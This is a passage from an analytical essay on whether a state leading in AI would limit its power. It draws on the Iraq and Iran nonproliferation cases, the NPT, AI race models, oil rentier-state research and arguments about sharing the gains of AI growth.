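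This worked much better than Washington realized. After the 2003 invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear program in 1991 and had not made a concerted effort to restart it. He had hoped to keep his scientists' expertise, but their skills had decayed.

The invasion and occupation of Iraq cost the United States more than $800 billion. Nearly 4,500 American soldiers died, and many times more Iraqis. The Bush administration had several motives, but its main public argument was that Iraq might be hiding weapons. A state that relies on suppression also risks fighting over programs that do not exist. This risk would be greater with AI, because a government could open a uranium plant to inspectors but could hardly prove that none of its researchers had a better algorithm.

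### Iran under agreement and under attack

The United States has tried to limit Iran's nuclear program by both consent and force. Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran gave up about 98 percent of its enriched uranium and removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It also accepted close monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors. These steps lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough fuel for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

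In return, Iran got relief from sanctions and access to tens of billions of dollars of its own frozen money. This cost the United States little money, but critics objected that Iran could spend the funds on armed groups abroad. They also disliked that the limits on centrifuges would begin to lift after ten years and the limit on uranium after fifteen. Iran kept its scientists and some of its centrifuges throughout.

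The agreement with Iran failed because the leading state left it. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within the limits. Iran began to exceed them the next year. By June 13, 2025, it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

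Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States joined in nine days later. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. This was more physical damage than the 2015 agreement had required. Early estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months, in a leaked report by the Pentagon's intelligence agency, to about two years, in the Pentagon's public statements.

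The strikes also ended the inspections that could have shown what was left. Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing prevented the visit. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran also has not told the inspectors what happened to its highly enriched uranium.

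A second, larger war began on February 28, 2026, and nuclear sites were attacked again (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). By October the war had cost the Pentagon $47.1 billion, including nearly $30 billion for munitions, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran war has cost Pentagon more than $47B* (2026). That figure excludes repairs to American bases damaged by Iranian missiles and drones. Ben Ari (2026), in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted*, adds that the war disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and drained political support in the United States.

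*Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran’s Nuclear Program. Here’s Where That Stands* (Jakes, 2026) cites officials and experts who said the war may have slowed the nuclear program but had not stopped it. Iran appeared to have enough near-weapons-grade fuel for up to ten bombs. American intelligence analysts did not expect more strikes to soften Iran’s negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat’s *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

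Suppression also had no obvious end. A ceasefire memorandum in June stopped most major strikes, but the United States kept up a naval blockade and occasional attacks. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly threatened to bomb another site, Pickaxe Mountain. On December 5, PBS News' *Iran says war with U.S. remains volatile* (2026) described a war with no end in sight.

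| Case | What the United States paid or gave up | Effect on the program | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | About $1 billion a year for air patrols, then more than $800 billion for invasion and occupation | Ended in 1991 and did not restart | Scientists whose skills were fading |
| Iran, agreement of 2015 | Sanctions relief | Time to a bomb's worth of fuel rose to about a year | Scientists, some centrifuges and inspectors to watch them |
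| Iran, attacks of 2025 and 2026 | At least $47.1 billion for the 2026 war alone | Enrichment plants destroyed or damaged, with the delay uncertain | Scientists and perhaps fuel for ten bombs, with no inspectors at the damaged sites |

These cases do not show that force always fails, since Iraq gave up its program after losing a war and under sanctions that most of the world helped to enforce. A leader in AI would be much stronger than the United States was in either case, but it would face more targets, and a stolen AI model is far easier to hide than half a ton of uranium.

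### What non-nuclear states got in return

Most countries without nuclear weapons have never had to be bombed or invaded to keep them that way. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, they promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognized nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament in good faith.

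In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) counts 190 states in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it. North Korea, which withdrew in 2003, is the only member to have left, and many governments do not consider its withdrawal valid.

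The Pentagon's bill for the 2026 Iran war would cover more than two centuries of IAEA inspections, which cost roughly $200 million a year. But the treaty only partly explains its members' restraint. Many did not want a bomb, and others, such as West Germany and Japan, could rely on American protection. The Quincy Institute, a Washington research group, also emphasizes the role of cooperation between the superpowers, and warns that American allies may now want their own nuclear arsenals.

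The nuclear powers gave up fairly little under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They kept their weapons, and their promise to disarm has no deadline. Other states still signed, partly because each gained from its neighbors' promises not to build nuclear weapons. Egypt, for example, had reason to want Libya not to have a bomb, whatever the United States did. A leader in AI could similarly offer each country some assurance that its neighbors were not building dangerous systems, and might give up much less that way than by offering money or territory.

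The comparison is also weaker because a country can get electricity from a reactor without having a bomb, whereas the AI that designs medicines may also be able to design weapons or improve itself. The leader would probably have to share the products of its best AI, or supervised access to it, rather than the AI itself.

### What the leader would offer

Once the American lead was clear, Aschenbrenner would offer China noninterference and shared benefits in return for nonproliferation, a deal that resembles the nuclear bargain. Amadori and colleagues quote his reasoning that China and other adversaries would see that "their only option is to come to the table".

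The deal assumes that the United States would value stability more than the freedom to change China's government. Once Chinese sabotage could no longer succeed, the United States would keep its word only if it had little to gain by breaking it or if its leaders thought they ought to keep it.

Others would make the offer sooner. In *Panda vs. Eagle*, Brakel (2024) replied to Aschenbrenner that cooperation with China would serve American interests much better than confrontation. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that Washington should reassure Beijing that it does not mean to undermine the Chinese government's authority. RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025) combines an agreement with a threat, on the assumption that the United States could, alone if necessary, stop anyone else from building superintelligence.

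Scher and colleagues ask much more of the leader. Their treaty would stop the United States and China as well as everyone else, and they acknowledge that it would give up the American lead. They think this would serve American interests because nobody knows how to control superintelligence and even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. A government that had already built a superintelligence and trusted it would not accept this reasoning. Scher and colleagues also admit that no government now has the political will to sign.

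The treaty would also rely partly on coercion. The United States and China would govern it through an executive council and offer other states security and access to AI for permitted uses. They would sanction states that refused and, if necessary, disrupt dangerous projects. Suppression should be much easier with both powers willingly sharing the work than if one had to suppress the other.

### When stopping serves the leader

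*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when a purely self-interested state would want to pause. A leader and a rival each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause. Their choices depend on the gap between them, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad it would be to lose control of the AI, and how uncertain the technology is. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and pausing removes it.

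As a simplified example with invented odds, suppose the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning if both states race or neither does, 95 percent if it alone races, and 55 percent if only the rival does. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 0. If the winner has raced, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that hurts both states.

| Harm from a catastrophe, compared with the value of a safe victory | Leader | Rival |
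|---|---|---|
| Half as large | Races | Races |
| Twice as large | Pauses | Races |
| Three times as large | Pauses | Pauses |

Roussel and colleagues call the case in the middle row "Subversion". The leader is willing to slow down, but the rival races in the hope of overtaking it. In this example, the rival can expect 0.25 from racing and 0.20 from pausing, while the leader can expect 0.42 if the rival races and 0.80 if it pauses. The leader could therefore win the rival's consent by giving it something worth a little over 0.05, far less than the 0.38 the leader would gain from the pause. This small transfer would be enough because the rival had a poor chance of winning anyway.

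Roussel and colleagues also identify a case they call "Trust", in which each state would pause if it could be sure that the other would. A treaty with good inspections would help most in this case. They find that a joint pause is also more likely when the winner's advantage is smaller, so a believable promise to share the benefits of AI could make states less eager to race.

The leader in this model has reason to stop because it has not won yet and fears its own technology. A state that had won safely would have neither reason, although it might still fear a catastrophe caused by someone else's AI. It would then want others to abstain while it continued developing AI, as the nuclear powers did with nuclear weapons.

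### How an agreement would end

Finke studies how states could leave an agreement to limit AI. He imagines one between China and NATO's members, with the United States about seven months ahead of China. He recommends that the agreement last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

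A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest-built leading data center so far took about four months. Members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

He assumes that no member could shut down another's AI, so members would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He notes that reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, but he is unsure whether they would. The agreement he describes therefore depends on the leader still wanting something from others.

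A leading state can sometimes act without a rival's consent if it wants less than to suppress that rival for good, as the history of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty shows. The United States accepted limits on missile defense in 1972, when the Soviet Union was its equal in nuclear weapons. It withdrew in 2002, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. President George W. Bush argued that the treaty kept the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. Russia objected but could do little to stop the withdrawal.

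### What would make suppression cheap

Believers in the dominance doctrine can reply that Iraq and Iran are poor precedents, because a dominant AI would search and fight far better than any army has. They assume what Delaney calls an "overwhelming" strategic advantage, meaning the leader can win while giving up almost nothing. Without that advantage, a leader certain to win might still have to divert resources from its own rapid growth.

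Whether AI would make suppression cheaper than consent depends on which costs it reduces. Suppose that under suppression, the leader spends $5 million a year watching each of 1,400 sites and fights a campaign as expensive as the 2026 Iran war every five years. It also faces a 2 percent chance each year of a war or an escaped program that would cost it $10 trillion. Under an agreement, the leader shares benefits worth $100 billion a year, inspections cost $1 million per site because the owners cooperate, and the yearly chance of such a disaster is 0.5 percent.

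| Yearly cost, in billions of dollars | Watching sites | Attacks or shared benefits | Expected loss from disaster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | 7 | 9 | 200 | 216 |
| Suppression, with watching and attacks ten times cheaper | 0.7 | 0.9 | 200 | 202 |
| Suppression, with the chance of disaster also ten times lower | 0.7 | 0.9 | 20 | 22 |
| Agreement | 1.4 | 100 | 50 | 151 |

All these figures except the cost of a campaign are invented, and they leave out the cooperation a leading state loses by attacking others and the freedom of action it gives up in an agreement. In this example, cheaper drones and better satellites hardly strengthen the case for suppression. Suppression becomes the better choice only when AI also makes disaster much less likely or much less harmful.

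To suppress rival AI programs for good, the leader would have to find nearly every secret program, including ones that Delaney suggests a state could put underground or spread across many locations, and stop them without provoking nuclear retaliation. Its defenses would also have to improve faster than small sites became dangerous, and its own AI would have to be secure, because a thief who copied it would not need a training program. All this would have to continue through decades of changes in government.

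Controlling the chip supply is the most plausible way to do much of this suppression with little effort. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant controls built into chips, and Finke describes proposals in which states hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt it by withholding them. If the leader made nearly all the world's chips and kept all the keys, it could switch off a suspicious data center without bombing it. Older chips without locks would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

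But other countries would have to buy the locked chips rather than build their own chip factories. They would be more likely to buy them if the chips were cheap and the leader rarely switched them off, so even this form of suppression would work best if the leader offered good terms.

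## What oil-rich states suggest about a power that lives on AI income

No state yet lives mainly on income from AI, but several have lived on oil income for decades. Foreigners pay for the oil and a small workforce can produce it, so these states' governments need fairly little from their own people. According to Premise 6, a leading state limits its own power only because it needs others. How oil-rich governments have treated their citizens and neighbors is some of the best evidence of what happens when a government needs others less.

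### A government that need not tax

The economist Hossein Mahdavy introduced the modern idea of a rentier state in a 1970 essay, mainly about Iran. Such a state relies on income from a resource and hardly needs to tax its people. *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987) lists four features: rent, meaning income from owning something scarce rather than from work, dominates the economy; much of it comes from abroad; only a few people help to produce it; and the government receives most of it. In the Arab oil states of the 1980s, oil supplied more than 90 percent of government revenue but employed no more than 3 percent of workers.

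Rulers who need taxes have often had to give taxpayers a say in return. Beblawi argues that people who pay virtually no tax demand much less political participation. Before oil, Kuwait's ruler depended on merchants for customs duties and loans, and in 1938 they forced him to accept an elected assembly, which lasted about six months. The political scientist Jill Crystal argues that the merchants later gave up their claim to a say in decisions in return for a share of the oil money. Beblawi describes how they got some of it by selling land to the government at prices that had little to do with its market value. The ruler was still buying the merchants' acquiescence, but he now gave them money rather than a say in government.

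Oil-rich governments have also paid their neighbors. Beblawi thinks they used aid to other Arab states much as they used handouts at home, to win allegiance or avoid trouble. After Egypt made peace with Israel in the late 1970s, they stopped supporting Egypt and gave more to Iraq, Syria and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which were better able to cause them trouble. If they gave aid mainly to avoid trouble, a state that nobody could threaten would have little reason to do the same.

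Foreign workers did less well, although the Gulf economies could not run without them. Beblawi found that Gulf governments restricted these workers' rights more tightly as oil income rose in the 1970s. The states could easily replace any one worker, so they did not have to offer foreign workers a say in government.

### The dispute over the resource curse

In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross tested whether oil holds back democracy, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He found that oil exporters were more authoritarian than otherwise similar countries, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. He also found at least limited support for three explanations. Oil money can let governments keep taxes low and hand out favors, it can pay for stronger security forces, and it can let the economy grow without the education and skilled work that tend to produce demands for democracy.

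Comparisons between countries can mislead, however. A weak government might fail to develop other industries, which would leave it both dependent on oil and authoritarian. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore tracked individual countries over time, using data going back to 1800. Of the 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, eight tended to become less democratic as resource income rose, 19 tended to become more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

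Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and raised two objections. First, studying only resource-rich countries cannot show how they would have developed without the resource. If oil states' average democracy score rose from 30 to 40 while other states' rose from 40 to 65, for example, the oil states would have become more democratic but fallen 15 points further behind.

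Their second objection, which matters more for AI, is that the curse seems to have appeared only once governments controlled the money. Until the 1970s, a few Western oil companies kept most of the rent from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over the companies' local operations or forced them to accept new terms. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

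The effect is fairly small. Andersen and Ross estimate that oil explains about 3 percent of the changes in oil producers' democracy scores after 1984. The effect may also be less general. Benjamin Smith and David Waldner, quoted in an H-Diplo roundtable (2024), think scholars have mistaken a few unusual Middle Eastern cases for a worldwide pattern.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply rentier-state theory to AI. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people both because people produce taxes and profits and because they can threaten those in power. The first reason would weaken if governments could live on taxes from AI companies instead. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's government revenue. If that figure rose toward the share of revenue that Norway (about 30 percent) or Saudi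 Arabia (75 percent) gets from oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun.

They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because it would not run out, would keep improving and could replace soldiers and officials too. Their argument overlaps with Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, but they focus on the incentives of those who collect the income.

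Some oil-rich dictatorships have treated their people well. Drago and Laine discuss Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received a little over $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's rate of infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on their people when they fear a revolt, and Oman's sultan faced a rebellion in his first years in power.

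Drago and Laine doubt that this protection would last, because AI surveillance and drones could make revolts hopeless. They put their hopes in democracy and in economies that still need human work.

### Whether oil states bind themselves less

A state may treat foreigners well for reasons like the two Drago and Laine give, because it gains from dealing with them or because they could hurt it. Applying the intelligence curse to foreign states is an inference, but research on oil gives it some support.

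In *Oil and International Cooperation*, Ross and Voeten examined which states joined international organizations between 1970 and 2005. They separated organizations that demand little from those that can make binding decisions or put pressure on members. The average state belonged to about 31 of the demanding kind. A country belonged to about 0.9 fewer of these once oil made up at least half of its exports, after correcting for its other characteristics. Becoming a democracy added about 0.4. Oil had no consistent effect on membership in organizations that demanded little. Major oil exporters also accepted less authority from international courts.

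Ross and Voeten's explanation is that states usually make such commitments to get foreign investment and access to foreign markets, and oil exporters can get both without them. In the 2000s, Chinese, Indian and Malaysian state companies invested heavily in Sudan's oil despite United Nations sanctions and massacres in Darfur. Importing countries rarely tax oil, so an exporter gains little by opening its own market in return. Ross and Voeten call their evidence for this explanation only suggestive.

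Mexico shows the same process in reverse. Between 1985 and 1999, oil fell from 80 percent of its exports to 10 percent. Mexico needed other customers, and in those years it joined the main world trade agreement, a free trade area with the United States and Canada, and more than twenty other economic agreements. This closely fits the cost explanation of self-binding, since Mexico accepted more limits once it needed more from others.

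But the average effect is modest, a loss of 0.9 memberships out of 31, or about 3 percent. Oil exporters still needed other states for many things, and a state that needed almost nothing from others might give up far more memberships.

### Oil and the willingness to fight

Attacking other states is much more harmful than declining to join organizations. In *Oil and Revolutionary Governments*, Colgan (2010) tested whether oil income makes attacks more likely. He defined a petrostate as a state whose net oil exports bring in at least 10 percent of its national output. Using records of disputes from 1945 to 2001, he counted how often each state started one by threatening, displaying or using force to change the status quo. On average, petrostates did this 94 percent more often than other states.

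Colgan expected oil to free leaders to take risks, because they can buy weapons and political support without asking taxpayers. Saddam Hussein kept power after failed wars against Iran and Kuwait, and Colgan knew of no petrostate leader who had lost power over a foreign adventure. By contrast, Argentina's General Galtieri fell within days of losing the Falklands War in 1982. But Colgan also expected oil to give leaders a reason to keep the peace, since war can interrupt exports and lead other countries to seize assets held abroad.

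Which effect is stronger should depend on what the leader wants. Colgan therefore looked separately at revolutionary governments, whose leaders came to power through force or mass uprisings and then transformed their societies. He expected these leaders to be more willing than others to take risks and use violence. The table gives his estimates for a country that is average in other respects.

| Disputes started per year | Little or no oil income | Petrostate |
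|---|---|---|
| Ordinary government | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Revolutionary government | 0.16 | 0.39 |

A revolutionary government adds 0.30 disputes a year in a petrostate, six times the 0.05 it adds in a country without oil. Under other governments, oil makes no clear difference to the number of disputes. Oil also doesn't seem to bring revolutionaries to power, since they governed about 16 percent of the time both in petrostates and in countries without oil.

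Colgan's data included only 125 country-years of revolutionary petrostates, many of them in the Middle East. Jang and Smith (2021), in *Pax Petrolica?*, reanalyzed his data along with two other sets and found more support for "petro-peace" than for petro-aggression. Their central charge is that the Iran–Iraq War alone created the apparent effect. Colgan (2021) quotes and responds to this charge in *Oil and War*. In his original study, he had removed important countries one at a time without changing the result. That does not fully answer the charge, because removing either Iran or Iraq leaves the other country's side of the war in the data.

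Studies disagree about whether petrostates get into more or fewer disputes when oil prices are high. Hendrix (2017), in *Oil prices and interstate conflict*, found that they got into more. Blankenship, Hasan and colleagues (2024) found that petrostates started about half as many disputes when prices were high as when prices were low.

This evidence is too unsettled to predict how often a rich AI state would start conflicts. Colgan's finding that oil money did not make ordinary governments aggressive is more useful. If he is right, leaders who don't depend on taxpayers mostly become more able to pursue the aims they already had. It would then matter a great deal who came to control a dominant state's AI, and a group that had seized power by force, as in Forethought's coup scenarios, would be especially dangerous to other countries.

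### How far AI income would resemble oil income

A leader in AI would share only some of Beblawi's four features.

| Feature of a rentier state | Arab oil states | A state leading in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rent dominates the economy | Yes | Only while others cannot offer similar AI |
| Much of the rent comes from abroad | Yes | Perhaps not, since its own economy could be the main customer |
| Few people produce it | Yes | Yes, if machines do most of the work |
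| The government receives most of it | Yes, especially after the 1970s | Only if it owns or heavily taxes the companies |

The first feature depends on keeping the lead. An oil field earns rent because nobody can copy it. Suppose a task costs an AI company $1 to run, and it can charge $10 because nobody else's model can do the task, so its rent is $9. If a rival then offers an equally good model for $1.50, the rent falls to 50 cents, and customers everywhere keep the rest of the gain. A state whose technology spread quickly might therefore never become a rentier, however useful its AI was.

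Who owns the AI matters too. American AI companies are private, and as long as they keep most of the profit, the United States would look more like an oil producer before the 1970s. The government would have to bargain with the companies over taxes, and they might use their influence to protect foreign customers and partners. But a government can take control of a few companies more easily than of millions of taxpayers, partly because data centers, like oil wells, are large, valuable and hard to hide. The oil producers took control within about a decade.

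Oil states also need foreigners in ways that an AI leader might not. They need buyers, which Colgan thinks is their main reason to keep the peace. Hugo Chávez of Venezuela often threatened to stop selling oil to the United States, but his government relied on the money and kept selling. An AI leader could use its AI to make goods for itself. Most oil states also rely on foreign equipment and engineers. An AI leader relies on foreign chip suppliers today, though it might eventually replace them.

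Many oil states also need a protector. Iraq conquered Kuwait within two days in August 1990, and Kuwait recovered its independence only because an American-led coalition drove the Iraqis out. De Soysa, Gartzke and Lie (2011) argue that powerful importers protect oil exporters to keep the oil flowing. They find that exporters fight fewer wars as a result but start more minor disputes, because a state with a strong protector can provoke its neighbors at less risk. A dominant AI state would have this security without a protector to restrain it.

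In all three respects, the record of oil states probably understates how free an AI leader would be. Oil income is also unreliable. Reason's *Are We Past 'Peak Petrostate'?* quotes Emma Ashford calling government spending in an oil-dependent state "a bet on the future price of oil". Falling prices pushed Indonesia, Malaysia and Mexico toward trade agreements they had resisted. Foreign governments might have to wait much longer for an AI leader to need them again.

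### Norway and the Gulf monarchies

Norway started producing oil in 1971, after more than sixty years as an independent democracy. Its courts, press and civil service already worked well. The government has put much of the oil income into a fund that invests abroad, and it limits how much it takes out each year. The fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Norway has stayed one of the world's most democratic countries.

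In the Gulf monarchies, ruling families controlled oil income from the start. Kuwait has had an elected parliament for much of the time since 1963, with more power than most in the region. Emirs suspended it in 1976 and 1986, and in 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. A parliament has trouble resisting a ruler who shuts it down if it does not supply the government's money.

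The contrast suggests that institutions survive better if they are in place before the income arrives. Andersen and Ross cite several studies in which oil helped dictatorships last but had, on average, no effect on democracies. Drago and Laine's examples in *The Intelligence Curse* include the Congo as well as Norway. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that these two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show what institutions achieved. The same objection applies to Norway and Kuwait. Norway was also already fairly rich and had other industries before its oil income arrived.

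Norway also never stopped needing its people. It still taxes wages and spending heavily, and Norwegians staff its companies, army and government. Its experience therefore shows that a democracy can receive a great deal of oil money and still tax its citizens and answer to them, but not that democratic institutions would survive if the government no longer needed citizens' taxes or work.

Norway's example is less reassuring for foreign states than for its own citizens, because Norway has been generous to foreigners with its money but much more reluctant to give them a say over its policy. Norwegian voters rejected membership in what is now the European Union in 1972, a year after oil production began, and again in 1994, when oil exports were at a record level. Ross and Voeten cite research that attributes this partly to oil, which Europe would buy whether or not Norway joined. Norway did accept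 many European market rules in return for market access. It also gives about 1 percent of its national income in foreign aid, one of the highest shares in the world.

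## What could give a dominant state reason for restraint

Norway gives aid to many countries that could not hurt it and have little that it needs. Under Premise 6, a leading state would have no reason for restraint except its need for other states. A dominant state might have other motives, but some of them would disappear once its lead was complete and likely to last.

### Not knowing who will win

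A state that might lose a contest has reason to want limits on the winner. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse imagines the United States and China deciding whether to share future resources. Each has 10 units today. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive advantage and end up with 10,000, while the other falls to 1.

Moorhouse assumes that both states value every tenfold increase in resources equally, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. An even chance of getting 10,000 or 1 is then worth only as much as a guaranteed 100, which is two tenfold increases above 1 and two below 10,000, so both states would much rather have 5,000 each. The table shows how this changes as one side becomes more likely to win.

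| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the rival would accept | Left over to bargain about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 | Nothing |

The leader would accept an even split only if its chance of winning was below about 92 percent. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* likewise suggests dividing the gains according to each side's chance of winning an all-or-nothing fight, so a side certain to lose would get almost nothing.

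Waiting also wastes some of the benefit. Suppose the odds are even today, but news next year will put one side or the other at 90 percent. The two states could bargain over 9,800 units of benefit now, but only 6,016 after the news. The leading state may still want to hold out for better terms, but Moorhouse shows that its rival could offer it enough to settle early.

The result depends on how likely governments think they are to win and on what they want. If each state were 95 percent sure of winning, each would demand at least 6,310 units, and there would not be enough for both. A state that valued every unit equally would also gain nothing from a deal, because it would value a gamble at its average payoff.

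Uncertainty can explain why a state would sign such an agreement, but not why it would honor it after winning, which is the commitment problem again. Moorhouse is more hopeful than not that states could find some way to enforce the deal, but is fairly unsure.

A winner might still doubt that its lead would last, which is the basis of Ikenberry's insurance motive. Suppose, using Moorhouse's numbers, that a winner that kept everything would fall to 1 unit if it later lost its lead, while one that had shared equally would keep its 5,000. Sharing would be better if the winner saw more than about a 7.5 percent chance of losing its lead. This assumes that the others would repay fair treatment if they took the lead. A state that was sure it would keep its lead would not have this reason to share.

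### Whether a winning coalition would split again

Davidson raises a different worry in the Forethought article on whether one country could outgrow the rest. He imagines 100 people who each control 1 percent of the economy. If larger economies grow faster, 51 of them can form a trading bloc and far outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. If everyone had the same chance of ending up in each winning group, a person would have a 51 percent chance of being in the first and a 26 percent chance of being in the second. People who foresaw this might prefer that nobody start.

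Davidson gives four reasons why this might not stop them. They might accept the risk, as coup leaders do even though a coup makes later coups more likely. They might share an ideology, such as a belief in democracy, and doubt that a smaller group among them would find an equally strong cause. They might use AI to make binding promises not to split. Or the winner might be a single country, whose government could stop half its economy from breaking away. He finds the points about ideology and government the most convincing.

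A shared ideology has not always kept allies together. China and the Soviet Union were both Communist and both opposed the United States, yet they became enemies in the 1960s and fought on their border in 1969. Members of a winning democratic coalition might also disagree about how to divide what they had won.

Davidson's point about government is harder to answer. In the earlier example, the United States produced 25 percent of the world's output and its allies 30 percent. If they outgrew everyone else together, the allies would have more than half of their combined output, and each side would have reason to worry about the other. If the United States outgrew everyone else alone, it would have no partners to worry about.

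The people running a dominant state could still fear one another. A faction that helped to subdue foreign countries might itself be subdued if another faction took control of the AI. This gives officials a reason to want limits on whoever governs, much as parties that expect to lose office strengthen the courts. But officials could protect themselves with limits that covered only their own citizens, which would not protect foreigners.

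### One percent of a much larger economy

Growth could make generosity very cheap for a dominant state. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year. If it grew a hundredfold and the government gave 1 percent of output to foreigners, they would receive as much each year as the whole country produces now, and Americans would keep 99 times that amount. The gift would be about $3,800 a year for each of the 7.9 billion people who live elsewhere, more than three times the World Bank's extreme-poverty line of $3 a day. After thousandfold growth, the same 1 percent would give each of them about $38,000 a year.

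In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman says that growth on this scale could make people hundreds of times richer if governments kept redistributing the same share of output as they do today. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggests that 1 percent of world output, shared fairly evenly, might let everyone live in luxury.

*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* considers a future in which only the United States gains wealth from AI and its government gives nothing to the rest of the world. If the wealth were great enough, the few rich Americans who cared about people abroad might still be able to end material poverty by themselves. But the essay also warns that AI could widen today's inequalities of power and then make them permanent, which charity would not change.

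Even if a dominant state would lose little by giving resources away, it would still need a reason to do so. In Moorhouse's example, where each tenfold increase in resources adds the same value, a winner that gave away 1 percent of its 10,000 units would lose only about 0.1 percent of what its victory was worth.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, examines one possible reason, which is that people usually run out of things they want for themselves before they run out of ways to help others. Someone with even a weak wish to do good might therefore give away most of a vast fortune, because another house or yacht would add little to their life.

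Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this will happen on its own. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income, even though most can already buy nearly anything they want. New technology would also create new things to want, such as thousands of extra years of life. And people who spend money on a cause may spend it on an ideology that does foreigners no good. Still, 6 percent is six times the share in the example above, so a dominant state could end extreme poverty without being more generous than today's billionaires.

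Collective decisions can also make weak concern count for more. Suppose each of a million citizens values a dollar of foreign aid at only a hundredth of a cent. None of them would give a dollar alone. But if a vote commits them all to give a dollar, together they fund a million dollars of aid, which each citizen values at $100. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* argues that people who care even a little about a shared goal might collectively shift all their spending toward it. They would first have to agree on the goal, and voters who wanted aid for foreigners might not want foreigners to have any power.

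### What growth cannot make plentiful

Economic growth does not make every good easier to share. Only one country can be the most admired or have the strongest army. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of people who want more galaxy-sized works of art than their rivals have. Such people would not want to share, however rich they became.

Even ordinary gifts to rivals can create security risks. The $30 trillion in the example equals the annual output of today's American economy, which pays for the world's most expensive armed forces. A rival that received a tenth of it could buy many weapons. A dominant state might therefore keep its rivals comfortable but weak, willingly giving them medicine and housing while refusing them factories and chips.

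Shulman expects a machine economy to reach a physical limit, the rate at which the Earth can release heat into space. If governments then had to share out permits to produce heat, the United States would get about 4 percent of them if they were allocated by population, or about 25 percent if they were allocated by present output. If it came to produce 90 percent of the world's output, it would have a great deal to lose from allocation by population.

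Control of space, which Davidson thinks could make a temporary lead permanent, raises the same problem on a larger scale. Shulman points out that a leader could claim much of the solar system and the oceans without entering any other state's territory. He thinks countries that contribute to American AI, such as the Netherlands, should therefore ask for assurances now, perhaps in a treaty. A leader that gave up half of space would lose the same share however rich it became. It might not mind if it valued each tenfold increase in its resources equally, but it would if it wanted to stay ahead of everyone else.

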